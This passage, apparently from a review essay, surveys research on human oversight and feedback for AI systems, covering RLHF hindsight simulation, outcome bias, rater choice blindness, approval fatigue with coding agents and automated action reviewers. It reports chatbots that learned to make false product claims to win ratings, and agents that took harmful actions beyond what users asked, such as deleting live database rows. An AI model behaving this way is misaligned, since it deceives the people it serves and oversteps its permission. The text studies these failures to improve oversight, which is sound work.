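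One group saw no explanation, a second saw the reasons for the verdict, and a third saw the reasons for the AI's uncertainty. In the d′ calculation for the table, choosing more research counts as rejecting the verdict.

| | Used a correct verdict | Used a wrong verdict | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 36% | 0.98 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 0.98 |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 1.03 |

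People who were given an explanation of the uncertainty used wrong verdicts less often (32% compared with 39%), but they also used fewer correct verdicts, and their ability to tell the two apart hardly changed. Looking only at wrong verdicts would therefore make explaining the uncertainty seem to work best. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. At most, the explanations made people slightly more or less strict about which verdicts they used.

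The explanations did affect how much people checked. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. An agent's fluent account of its plan might similarly lead a reviewer to skip the customer records. In this experiment, the reduced checking did no measurable harm, perhaps because the explanations summarised the documents well enough. Warren and colleagues attribute much of people's ability to judge the verdicts to the evidence. That is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show what people would have done without it.

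In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to judge whether sentences from an AI's answers were accurate. An AI fact-checker that searched the web judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only about 60% of the time, and people did better. The researchers therefore tested ways to help people with these sentences. They assigned raters to ten groups of about 72, one of which worked without help.

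Unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw the fact-checker's search results and the passages it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. Adding the reasoning and verdict removed the overall benefit. Raters who saw them were right 86% of the time when the verdict was correct, compared with 71% for unaided raters, but did clearly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The search results and passages alone raised accuracy to 79% when the fact-checker was right and did not measurably lower it when the fact-checker was wrong.

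Another group saw two complete cases, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This resembles consider-the-opposite, except that a machine generates the opposing arguments. The second case seems to have prevented the overreliance that a single case caused, but raters were no more accurate than without help, even when the fact-checker's own verdict was correct. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored both cases. Two well-written arguments could also have cancelled each other out. Either way, reading an agent's best cases for and against a plan may not help an approver judge it, at least if nothing shows which case the facts support.

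The result for evidence alone is promising but uncertain. Its p-value was 0.023, and the researchers tested nine kinds of help, so one result about that strong could easily arise by chance. They then repeated parts of the experiment with raters from the same pool, who had become more practised. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. This time, evidence alone made no clear difference, and showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence together made people significantly less accurate.

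Jain and colleagues conclude that help can stop working as people improve. A first result that was due to chance would produce a similar pattern, though chance wouldn't explain why the fullest form of help became harmful. Either way, a company that tests its approval form on new reviewers should test it again after they have had some practice. Its tests should include a group that sees the plan and the evidence but not the agent's verdict.

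Dividing the work between the AI fact-checker and people helped more reliably than any display. When the fact-checker decided the sentences it was confident about and a majority vote of unaided people decided the rest, accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. When the human raters were given evidence, it reached 91.3%. This approach depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, and on people making different mistakes from the AI. For database plans, the company would have to check both conditions on old cases before letting any plan through without a reviewer.

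## Training experiments: what happens when the feedback question changes

A wrong rating in training can affect everything the model does afterwards, not just one database as a wrong approval does. For example, if raters favor a reassuring tone, training makes the model more reassuring. Researchers have tried to prevent this by showing raters what the AI's advice leads to, rewording the question, and giving less weight to answers that look biased.

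### Rating advice after seeing where it leads

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise customers in a simulated shop. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution (a very sharp picture) and have three to choose from. The chatbot can see each television's specifications, but the customer has to ask about them. In ordinary RLHF, the customer would rate the chatbot at the end of the conversation, before finding out what the television is like.

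A rating at that point depends on what the customer expects. Suppose a television is worth 1 to the customer if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. If p is the probability that it does, its expected value is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Liang and colleagues call this the foresight value when p is the customer's own belief. A chatbot can raise it by lying. If the customer is 95% sure of getting 8K, the foresight value is 0.90, even if the television doesn't have it. For the hindsight value, p comes from a separate model of the world, which predicts the outcome without access to the conversation. If that model's probability is 5%, the hindsight value is −0.90, whatever the chatbot told the customer.

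Hindsight simulation uses this second value by delaying the rating:

1. The chatbot answers the customer's questions.
2. The customer buys one of the televisions or leaves.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, for example that the television turns out not to have 8K resolution.
4. The customer learns this outcome and only then judges the chatbot.

The training used a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, instead of people. It played the customer, simulated the outcomes and chose the better of two shops' chatbots. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 of these comparisons for each kind of advice to train two smaller models, which were old by 2026 standards.

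The researchers calculated a utility for each visit to measure whether customers got what they needed. The utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if the purchase doesn't meet the customer's requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. In one example, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Televisions A ($1,860) and C ($1,438) had it, but the specifications for television B ($1,010) didn't include the resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that B had 8K, and the customer bought it, for a utility of −1. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C, the cheapest suitable television, for a utility of 1. Buying A would have scored 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

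During training on immediate feedback, simulated customers became more satisfied while their utility fell. One model ended at an average utility of −0.71, so its customers would have done better buying nothing. The same model trained on hindsight feedback reached 0.18.

### Real shoppers

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the trained chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. Half of them got a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half got one trained with hindsight. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

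| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

In the first row, people gave the two chatbots about the same immediate rating, although one of them often led people to buy the wrong product. A company that asked only "How satisfied are you?" at the end of the chat would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

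This is the strongest evidence so far that changing when feedback is given can improve a model, because the researchers measured what people ended up with as well as what they thought of it. But people only tested the finished chatbots, and a language model took their place during training. To support this substitution, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people about each of ten scenarios, and the majority preferred the same shop as the language model every time. Ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 70%, and the majority votes don't show how many people disagreed.

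The shop was also unusually simple. A product either met the requirement or didn't, so the outcome was easy to simulate and judge. People who bought nothing got no further information, so anyone the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a suitable product never found out. The utility measure doesn't capture this mistake either, since leaving without buying scores 0 even when the shop has exactly what the customer wants.

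The training had a similar gap. Liang and colleagues mostly used partial hindsight, in which the customer learns about the chosen product but not the others. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, and the chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the one at $950. The customer bought it, and the outcome confirmed that the racks were adjustable. The utility was 770/950, or 0.81. Showing consequences had discouraged false claims about the product the customer bought, but the customer had no way of knowing about the cheaper model. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that reveals everything, in which satisfaction and utility rose together.

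### When the outcome misleads

A well-known objection to judging advice by its results is that good decisions can turn out badly and reckless ones can turn out well. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students read about a man with heart disease whose physician chose an operation that kills 8% of patients. They rated the decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the physician knew the same things in both cases. This is outcome bias, which is related to hindsight bias. People with outcome bias judge a decision by its result even when they know the exact odds.

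Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) replicated the effect in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, using the heart case with 692 people who each read about only one outcome. Ratings were 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after a success than after a death, so someone who read about a success would rate the decision higher than someone who read about a death roughly 71 to 78% of the time. Even people who said the outcome shouldn't count showed the bias (d = 0.64), so telling raters to ignore luck is unlikely to be enough.

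Revealing what the other options would have led to can also bias people. Baron and Hershey described a man who chose a sure $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, and 9.3 if they learned that it would have paid $300. A display that told the dishwasher customer about every product would fill the gap in partial hindsight, but the same display for risky plans could let raters be swayed by luck in how the rejected plans would have turned out, as well as in how the chosen plan did.

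Baron and Hershey also say that an outcome is fair evidence about a decision if the decision maker knew more than the judge, especially if the decision maker had a reason to deceive. Both were true in Liang and colleagues' shop, where the chatbot had the specifications, the customer didn't, and training rewarded the chatbot for pleasing the customer. A television without 8K resolution therefore revealed a false claim rather than bad luck, so the objection has little force there.

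It matters much more for plans that involve chance. Suppose one plan for the customer database skips the backup, which saves an hour but carries a 1% risk of destroying the records, and another plan makes the backup. If a rater sees one simulated outcome for each plan, the risky plan will look better 99 times out of 100. Under the usual RLHF formula with β = 1, a reward model trained on those choices would give the risky plan a reward about 4.6 higher than the safe one. This would happen even if losing the records would bankrupt the company, because a comparison records which outcome was better but not by how much.

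Scores from 1 to 7 hardly help. If a risky plan destroys the database in 1 of 100 runs, and raters give it 7 when it works and 1 when it fails, it averages 6.94. A safe plan then loses if raters deduct even one point for its delay. It would be better to show raters how many of 100 simulated runs destroyed the database, so that they judge the risk instead of a single result.

### What the simulator doesn't know

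A simulator can also be wrong, but Liang and colleagues argue that its errors don't depend on what the chatbot says, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for distorting them. They tested a weaker simulator that used the same small model they were training. Average utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator and −0.71 for immediate feedback, so in the shop even a less accurate simulation was far better than none.

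Their argument covers persuasion but not fixed blind spots. Suppose a simulator of database plans always leaves out email refusals. The agent's messages didn't cause this error and can't make it worse. But a plan that skips the check on refusals will finish sooner and look just as safe, so raters will prefer it and training will produce more plans like it, even if the agent never deceives the simulator.

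Independence is also harder to achieve for plans than for shopping advice. A television has the same resolution whatever the chatbot says about it, so the simulator can ignore the conversation. But a plan determines what happens, so the simulator has to read it. If one step is "merge duplicates safely", a language model may simulate a safe merge because of that wording. Running the agent's actual commands on a copy of the database would avoid this.

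How far ahead the simulation looks matters too. Liang and colleagues prove that if evaluators see real outcomes for N steps, the comparison between two options can be off by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much each step counts relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the possible error is 4.3 after 7 steps and 0.38 after 30. The proof covers only what happens after the last step. It doesn't cover mistakes in the simulation itself, and a simulation that ends after a week will miss a warranty claim in the spring however accurate it is.

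### Judging the result so far or the choice

Developers also have to decide what a rater's preference means. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied this with a game in which a van drives across a grid. The van loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Raters compared two short stretches of driving.

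They could compare the points the van earned on each stretch, called the partial return, or the points it lost on each stretch relative to the best possible driving, called regret. In a game without chance, regret is the best total available from the start of the stretch minus the best total still available after it, including the points earned on the stretch.

In this invented example, the van starts five moves from the goal and makes three moves. On one route it picks up a coin but ends up further away.

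| | Coin route | Direct route |
|---|---|---|
| Points so far (partial return) | −2 | −3 |
| Moves left to the goal | 6 | 2 |
| Best possible final total | 42 | 45 |
| Regret | 3 | 0 |

Under the logistic formula with β = 1, a rater who judges by partial return would choose the coin route 73% of the time, while one who judges by regret would choose the direct route 95% of the time. If raters judge by regret but the developers assume partial return, the reward model has to fit preferences against the route with more points, and it might do so by assigning coins a negative value.

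Partial return resembles narrow framing, since it counts only what the rater is looking at. Regret also counts better actions the agent could have taken and later consequences. In the database example, a rater using partial return would notice that the merge removed 4,000 duplicates, while one using regret would also ask whether the company could still recover a lost email refusal. The distinction matters little when developers score each response as a single action, but it will matter more as they train agents on long tasks.

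### Three ways to move raters

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to judge by whichever measure the developers assumed, partial return or regret. They displayed that measure for each stretch, taught people to calculate it, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The partial-return version was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret version was "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

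| | Moved judgments towards partial return | Moved judgments towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching, same game | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching, then a different game | Yes | No |
| New question only | Slightly | No clear effect |

Showing the numbers on the screen worked, but developers can only do that if they already know the correct rewards, in which case they wouldn't need raters. Teaching is more practical. The lessons on regret may have failed to carry over to a new game because they were tiring, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect. The lessons also had less room to improve people's judgments. Even without lessons, regret matched people's judgments in the new game better than partial return matched the judgments of people who had been taught it. The people without lessons had studied the rules and could see the whole map, so they considered later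 consequences without a prompt. A reviewer who can't see the tax rule or the billing system would find that much harder.

Evidence on the effect of the question's wording is limited. Each wording had only nine raters, and the researchers excluded 33 of the 60 people they recruited, mostly for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. The statistical test also treated hundreds of judgments as independent, although each rater supplied about 50 of them. The small effect of "better immediate outcomes" (p < 0.05) is therefore less certain than it looks.

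A further experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so a good choice could have an unlucky result. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" should have led people to judge the choice and disregard the luck, but it had no clear effect. "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people count where the van ended up. It had no clear effect of that kind, but it did move people towards regret. With ten raters per question, this could be a fluke. At the least, designers can't assume that a question will have the effect its wording suggests.

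Moving the judgments and improving the training turned out to be separate matters. In most cases, the reward learned from the altered judgments led to better driving. But when people learned to judge by partial return and then rated the same game, their answers fitted the assumption much better and the resulting driving was worse. (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues nevertheless write in their conclusion that all the teaching improved the learned rewards.)

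They attribute the failure to a weakness of partial return. If two stretches both have three moves, adding 2 points to every move raises both totals by 6 and leaves the comparison unchanged, so the comparison can't show whether a move loses a point or earns one. If the van earns a point for every move, it is rewarded for driving on and never reaching the goal. The raters did exactly as they were taught, which was to leave out the information that would have ruled this out.

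Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting judgments of both partial return and regret. Partial return captures that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while regret captures that buying the ticket was a mistake. Raters of database plans could answer one question about what happened to the records and another about whether the plan was sensible given what the agent knew. Outcome bias would probably affect their judgment of the plan, so they should give it before they see the outcome.

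### Correcting the answers afterwards

Developers who can't ask raters again can still use the method of Horter and colleagues, which gives less weight to comparisons that look biased by lowering β. A language model estimates the probability D that a bias influenced the rater's choice, and then

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

where θ is the value of D at which the weight falls to one half, and k controls how suddenly it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a comparison with D = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. In their main experiment they used k = 30 and θ = 0.40, so the weight drops from 0.95 to 0.05 between D = 0.3 and D = 0.5. That comes close to deleting every comparison the language model suspects.

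This lets a minority of raters prevail. Suppose three comparisons favor a biased answer and one favors the correct answer. If the language model detects the bias each time, the three biased comparisons have a combined weight of about 0.15, while the correct one has a weight of 0.95. When Horter and colleagues trained a model on labels in this ratio, it answered 67.6% of test questions correctly, compared with 1.8% with the usual fixed β and 42.4% before training.

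The 1.8% figure shows how thoroughly a model can learn a shared mistake. But the biased labels were artificial, and the questions covered well-known biases that a language model might recognise from textbooks. The correction worked only where the language model could spot the bias. Results improved by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias it identified with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four it identified less than 55% of the time.

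An omission could easily fall into the second group. If the raters and the language model all overlook the email refusals, D will be low and the mistaken comparison will keep its full weight. The same could happen with a bias that can't be detected in the text, such as one caused by stressful working conditions that many raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) raise this possibility in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* but have not yet tested it.

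Someone also has to decide what counts as a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a language model overrules people's stated preferences. Their test questions had a correct or least biased answer, which makes overruling easier to defend. It is harder to defend when a rater prefers the slower database plan, because the rater might be overcautious or might know something about the company that the language model doesn't.

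### Raters who don't notice a switch

Developers might hope to catch bad ratings by asking people to explain them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how well people keep track of their own choices. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For four of the pairs, Wu used the next page to present the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected, and asked why it was better.

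People reported the switch in only 9% of the 200 cases. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a switch "choice blindness". One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the switch, they praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

Some of the remaining 91% still seemed to remember their original choice. In 34.5% of all cases, the explanation matched the answer the person had originally chosen, though they didn't mention the switch. In another 35.5%, the explanation was too vague to show which answer it described ("Good response. I like it"). People clearly justified the answer they had rejected in only 21% of cases. Across the whole study, including a questionnaire at the end, 40% of participants showed some awareness that something was wrong.

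The experiment shows that a plausible explanation is poor evidence that someone had a good reason for choosing. If an approval form has a "Why?" question after the verdict, reviewers may give reasons they have just made up. Asking them what the plan must not damage before they see the plan avoids that problem. The result does not mean that 91% of ratings are unreliable, because ordinary rating systems record the choice immediately and nobody switches it afterwards. Wu's page also hid the other answer, which made the switch harder to notice.

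Wu also tested how mistaken labels affect a reward model by reversing some of the choices in a large public set of human comparisons. Reversing 10% of them at random lowered a small model's accuracy on unaltered test comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. The average difference in reward between preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of the labels were wrong, or 33% for a larger model. Some of this shrinkage is harmless, since a model trained on noisier labels should make less confident predictions but can still rank the answers the same way.

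Mistakes on close calls did more harm. When Wu reversed the 30% of comparisons in which the two answers were hardest to tell apart, the difference in reward almost disappeared. Reversing the easiest 30% left most of the difference intact. Raters probably make more mistakes on close calls, so random reversals may understate the harm from raters' actual mistakes.

Wu's accuracy check at least used test labels that he had not altered. A company usually gets its test labels from the same raters who supplied the training labels. If all of those raters overlook email refusals, a reward model that also overlooks them will match the test labels perfectly. To find the omission, the company would have to let the trained agent clean up copies of old databases, then count the email refusals that remain.

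## Observations of oversight in everyday use

Most participants in these experiments answered a new question only a few times, but a reviewer at work may see the same question fifty times in a morning. Hardly any evidence shows whether prompts about alternatives or consequences still help after months of repetition. The closest evidence concerns a much simpler question, the request for permission that a coding agent shows before it runs a command.

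### What an approval rate shows

Anthropic has published two figures for how often users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve the agent's prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%. Neither explains how Anthropic counted, so the difference may not be a real increase. Both argue for "auto mode", in which a second model checks the agent's actions in place of the user, so Anthropic had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

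Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a 97% approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers are clicking carelessly. In an invented example, two reviewers each see 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous.

| | Dangerous requests rejected (of 10) | Safe requests rejected (of 990) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 9 | 21 | 97% |
| Careless reviewer | 1 | 29 | 97% |

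OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode approves even more. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 720 of a typical 10,000 actions by Codex, the company's coding agent, would have interrupted the user for approval. The automated reviewer rejected only 7 of these, an approval rate of 99%. Yet in a separate test on artificial cases, it rejected 90% of the actions that went dangerously beyond what the user had asked for. A company can't judge an overseer by its approval rate alone, because the rate doesn't show which requests were dangerous.

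### A dangerous command among the routine ones

In an Anthropic experiment, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) rejected the command they were shown, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers approved 800 of the commands that auto mode blocked, and rejected 6 that it allowed. Testers who saw the command early in a session rejected it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

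That drop is the most direct evidence here for approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues treat the problem as established, but the sources they cite for it include Anthropic's own engineering article, an anonymous online encyclopedia and a study of boredom among people supervising uncrewed vehicles. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop comes from comparing different people. Testers who clicked through requests quickly may have reached their fiftieth sooner, and they might have approved the command whenever it appeared.

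The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where deleting a file harmed no one. People probably take more care with their own projects. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands. Their discrimination (d′) was about 0.8 if they rejected 3% of them, as ordinary users do with requests in general, and zero if they rejected 13.6% of the harmless commands too.

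Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one for harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The comparison supports the experiment but adds little to it, because users chose their own modes and tasks, and because it excludes sessions that the safety systems didn't flag.

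Auto mode doesn't solve the problem of narrow framing either. In the version Anthropic first described, the checking model saw only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions that overstepped the user's request. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Such a check might well stop a mass deletion in the customer database, but it couldn't account for a tax rule the user never mentioned.

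### People who stop the questions

Questions in permission requests can't help users who have turned those requests off. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover anything written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off altogether. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where "a sizable minority" of users had allowed every command beginning with the word "python".

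These users make the 97% figure even harder to interpret, because it covers only the requests that people still see. Users who have silenced all the routine requests should be approving less than 97% of the rest, and those who have silenced every request aren't counted.

People who turn off approval requests can still oversee an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had reached 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of checking every step.

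That is plausible, but the comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who completed 750 sessions by the following February averaged about five a day, and may have worked differently from the start. Not all of the interruptions are corrections. Claude classified 32% as supplying missing technical context or correcting something, and 17% as responses to the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much. The data don't show how many serious mistakes users caught, or whether they caught them in time.

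### Plans receive more attention than commands

In Anthropic's data, Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests, but the same users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. This is encouraging for anyone designing feedback questions, because it suggests that people still consider some kinds of question before answering.

Rejecting a plan doesn't show that a user judges plans well. A plan is a first proposal, and users may reject it just to ask for a change. Plans may also contain more faults than single commands. But plans come up less often than commands and before any work has been done, when changing course is easy. If a company can ask only one searching question, it should probably ask it when a user reviews a plan.

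Some developers already ask questions that counteract narrow framing, without a feedback form to prompt them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Many drafted plans with their agents, and one described challenging the agent with questions like "why do you think we need two classes?" They did this partly to save work later, because reviewing code someone else wrote is slow, and every correction means reviewing it again.

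After all that effort on the plan, some of them relied on it too much. The claim that developers treat a plan as a faithful account of what the agent will do comes from these interviews, and Dhanorkar and colleagues cite five of the 17 developers for it. One said of the agent's work, "I just look at the plan". The developers had other shortcuts for reviewing finished work:

- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
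- They skimmed the agent's summaries and the list of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One had released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after checking that every line "looked legit".

In the database clean-up, a test that counts the remaining duplicates would pass even if the merge had lost every record of someone refusing email. A summary of the changes might not mention refusals either. These shortcuts are only as reliable as the tests and the summary, and the agent may have written both.

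Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that these shortcuts are necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. They may be right, but the interviews can't show what the developers missed by taking them, because nobody compared the developers' reviews with the faults in the code. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the developers mostly gave their agents small tasks. Agents now work for much longer on their own, which makes the shortcuts more tempting and the plan a less complete guide to what the agent did.

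Agents sometimes broaden the choice themselves. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 completed turns, Claude Code's most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). This is close to the form with three database options, without anyone having to design one. But the agent picks the alternatives, so they may all share its blind spots, and the data don't show whether users chose better than they would have with a single plan.

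Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" They cite two sources, including an experiment by Ghosh and colleagues in which a question about assumptions did better than "what if" but not clearly better than no question. The benefit was therefore uncertain even when the question was new to people. A company that adopts the recommendation should expect any benefit to shrink with repetition, and should save the question for the few approvals that matter most.

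Mitchell and colleagues warn that if a developer trains agents on approvals from tired reviewers, the agents may learn to write confident, simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even harder. They offer no evidence that this has happened.

### Favorable ratings for harmful conversations

Some evidence points to a similar problem in ordinary chats. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with what they call disempowerment potential, which could leave people with false beliefs, with moral judgments that weren't really their own, or with actions that went against their values. In severe cases, the AI confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy against them or scripted a user's messages to a partner word for word.

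One study analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 without researchers reading them. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded problems in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe problem, the potential for severely distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe problems of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

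To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline.

The model's grading was fairly rough. Over 95% of its grades were within one level of a person's, but on a four-level scale it could still confuse mild with moderate, the boundary that matters for the ratings. Users also chose whether to click a thumb, and people who are pleased to hear that they were right all along may be especially likely to click. "Potential" doesn't mean that anyone came to harm. Sharma and colleagues suggest that some people may simply like to defer to somebody else.

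Some users clearly came to harm, because they came back and said so. One group had sent partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted, and later expressed regret with remarks like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs of such harmful actions in 0.018% of conversations and of harmful false beliefs in 0.048%. They regard these as minimum figures, since most people who regret a message won't return to tell the chatbot.

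The people who regretted their messages would presumably have given a lower rating a day later, much as Liang and colleagues' shoppers did once they knew what they had bought. But most of the users who had acted on a false belief still held it, so they would have given another thumbs-up if asked later. Delaying the question helps only when people find out in the meantime that they were wrong, which may never happen with an imagined conspiracy. The same could be true when a customer's refusal of emails is lost, if the customer never complains to the company about the unwanted email.

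Ratings like these matter because developers may train models on them. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model on artificial prompts. Its developers had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher.

### A compulsory question about consequences

The largest trial of a consequence prompt involved researchers instead of overseers. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible good and bad consequences. Researchers had to consider outcomes that their work gave them little reason to think about, much as a designer would want the reviewer of a plan to do.

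Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, sorted a sample of broader impact statements by theme. Authors wrote about bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, among other things, and some recommended ways to limit the harm. The statements also differed in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed.

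The requirement got people to write about consequences well outside their technical results, but it is unclear whether it improved their foresight. Every author had to answer, so there was no comparison group, and some might have discussed the same consequences anyway. They were also writing for the people who would decide whether to accept their paper, which gave them a reason to sound responsible without admitting to anything serious.

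Specific statements would be the easiest to learn from. "Landlords will use this method to screen tenants" can turn out wrong, which is hardly possible for "this method could be misused". Similarly, a company reading an approval form learns much more from "will delete 300 customers with open warranties" than from "may affect some customers". Enough time has passed since 2020 to check the specific predictions and compare them with predictions from people who read the same papers but didn't have to write a statement.

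In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that includes a question about whether authors have discussed negative social impacts. The checklist is quicker to complete, but an author can tick a box without imagining any particular consequence. Nobody had measured whether the statements worked, so the change doesn't show that they had failed.

### The legal duty to oversee

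The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The database clean-up would probably fall outside this requirement. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act, overseers must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, override or reverse them, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. This requirement was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest.

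Staying alert to a bias is a weak safeguard on its own, because people may not notice when it affects them. When Heerma van Voss and colleagues asked risk analysts and students how biased they were compared with other people, the answers were unrelated to their confirmation bias scores. The Act doesn't prescribe what an approval screen should ask, whether it should show alternatives, or how many decisions one person may make in an hour. A company could therefore give its overseers a training video and an "Approve?" button, and argue that it had made them aware of the bias.

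Mitchell and colleagues suggest a more demanding check, planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether overseers catch them. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. The company could occasionally give the reviewer a database plan that loses email refusals, and stop the plan before it runs if the reviewer approves it. Some planted plans should have a missing step and others a wrong one, and the company should also count how many sound plans the reviewer rejects.
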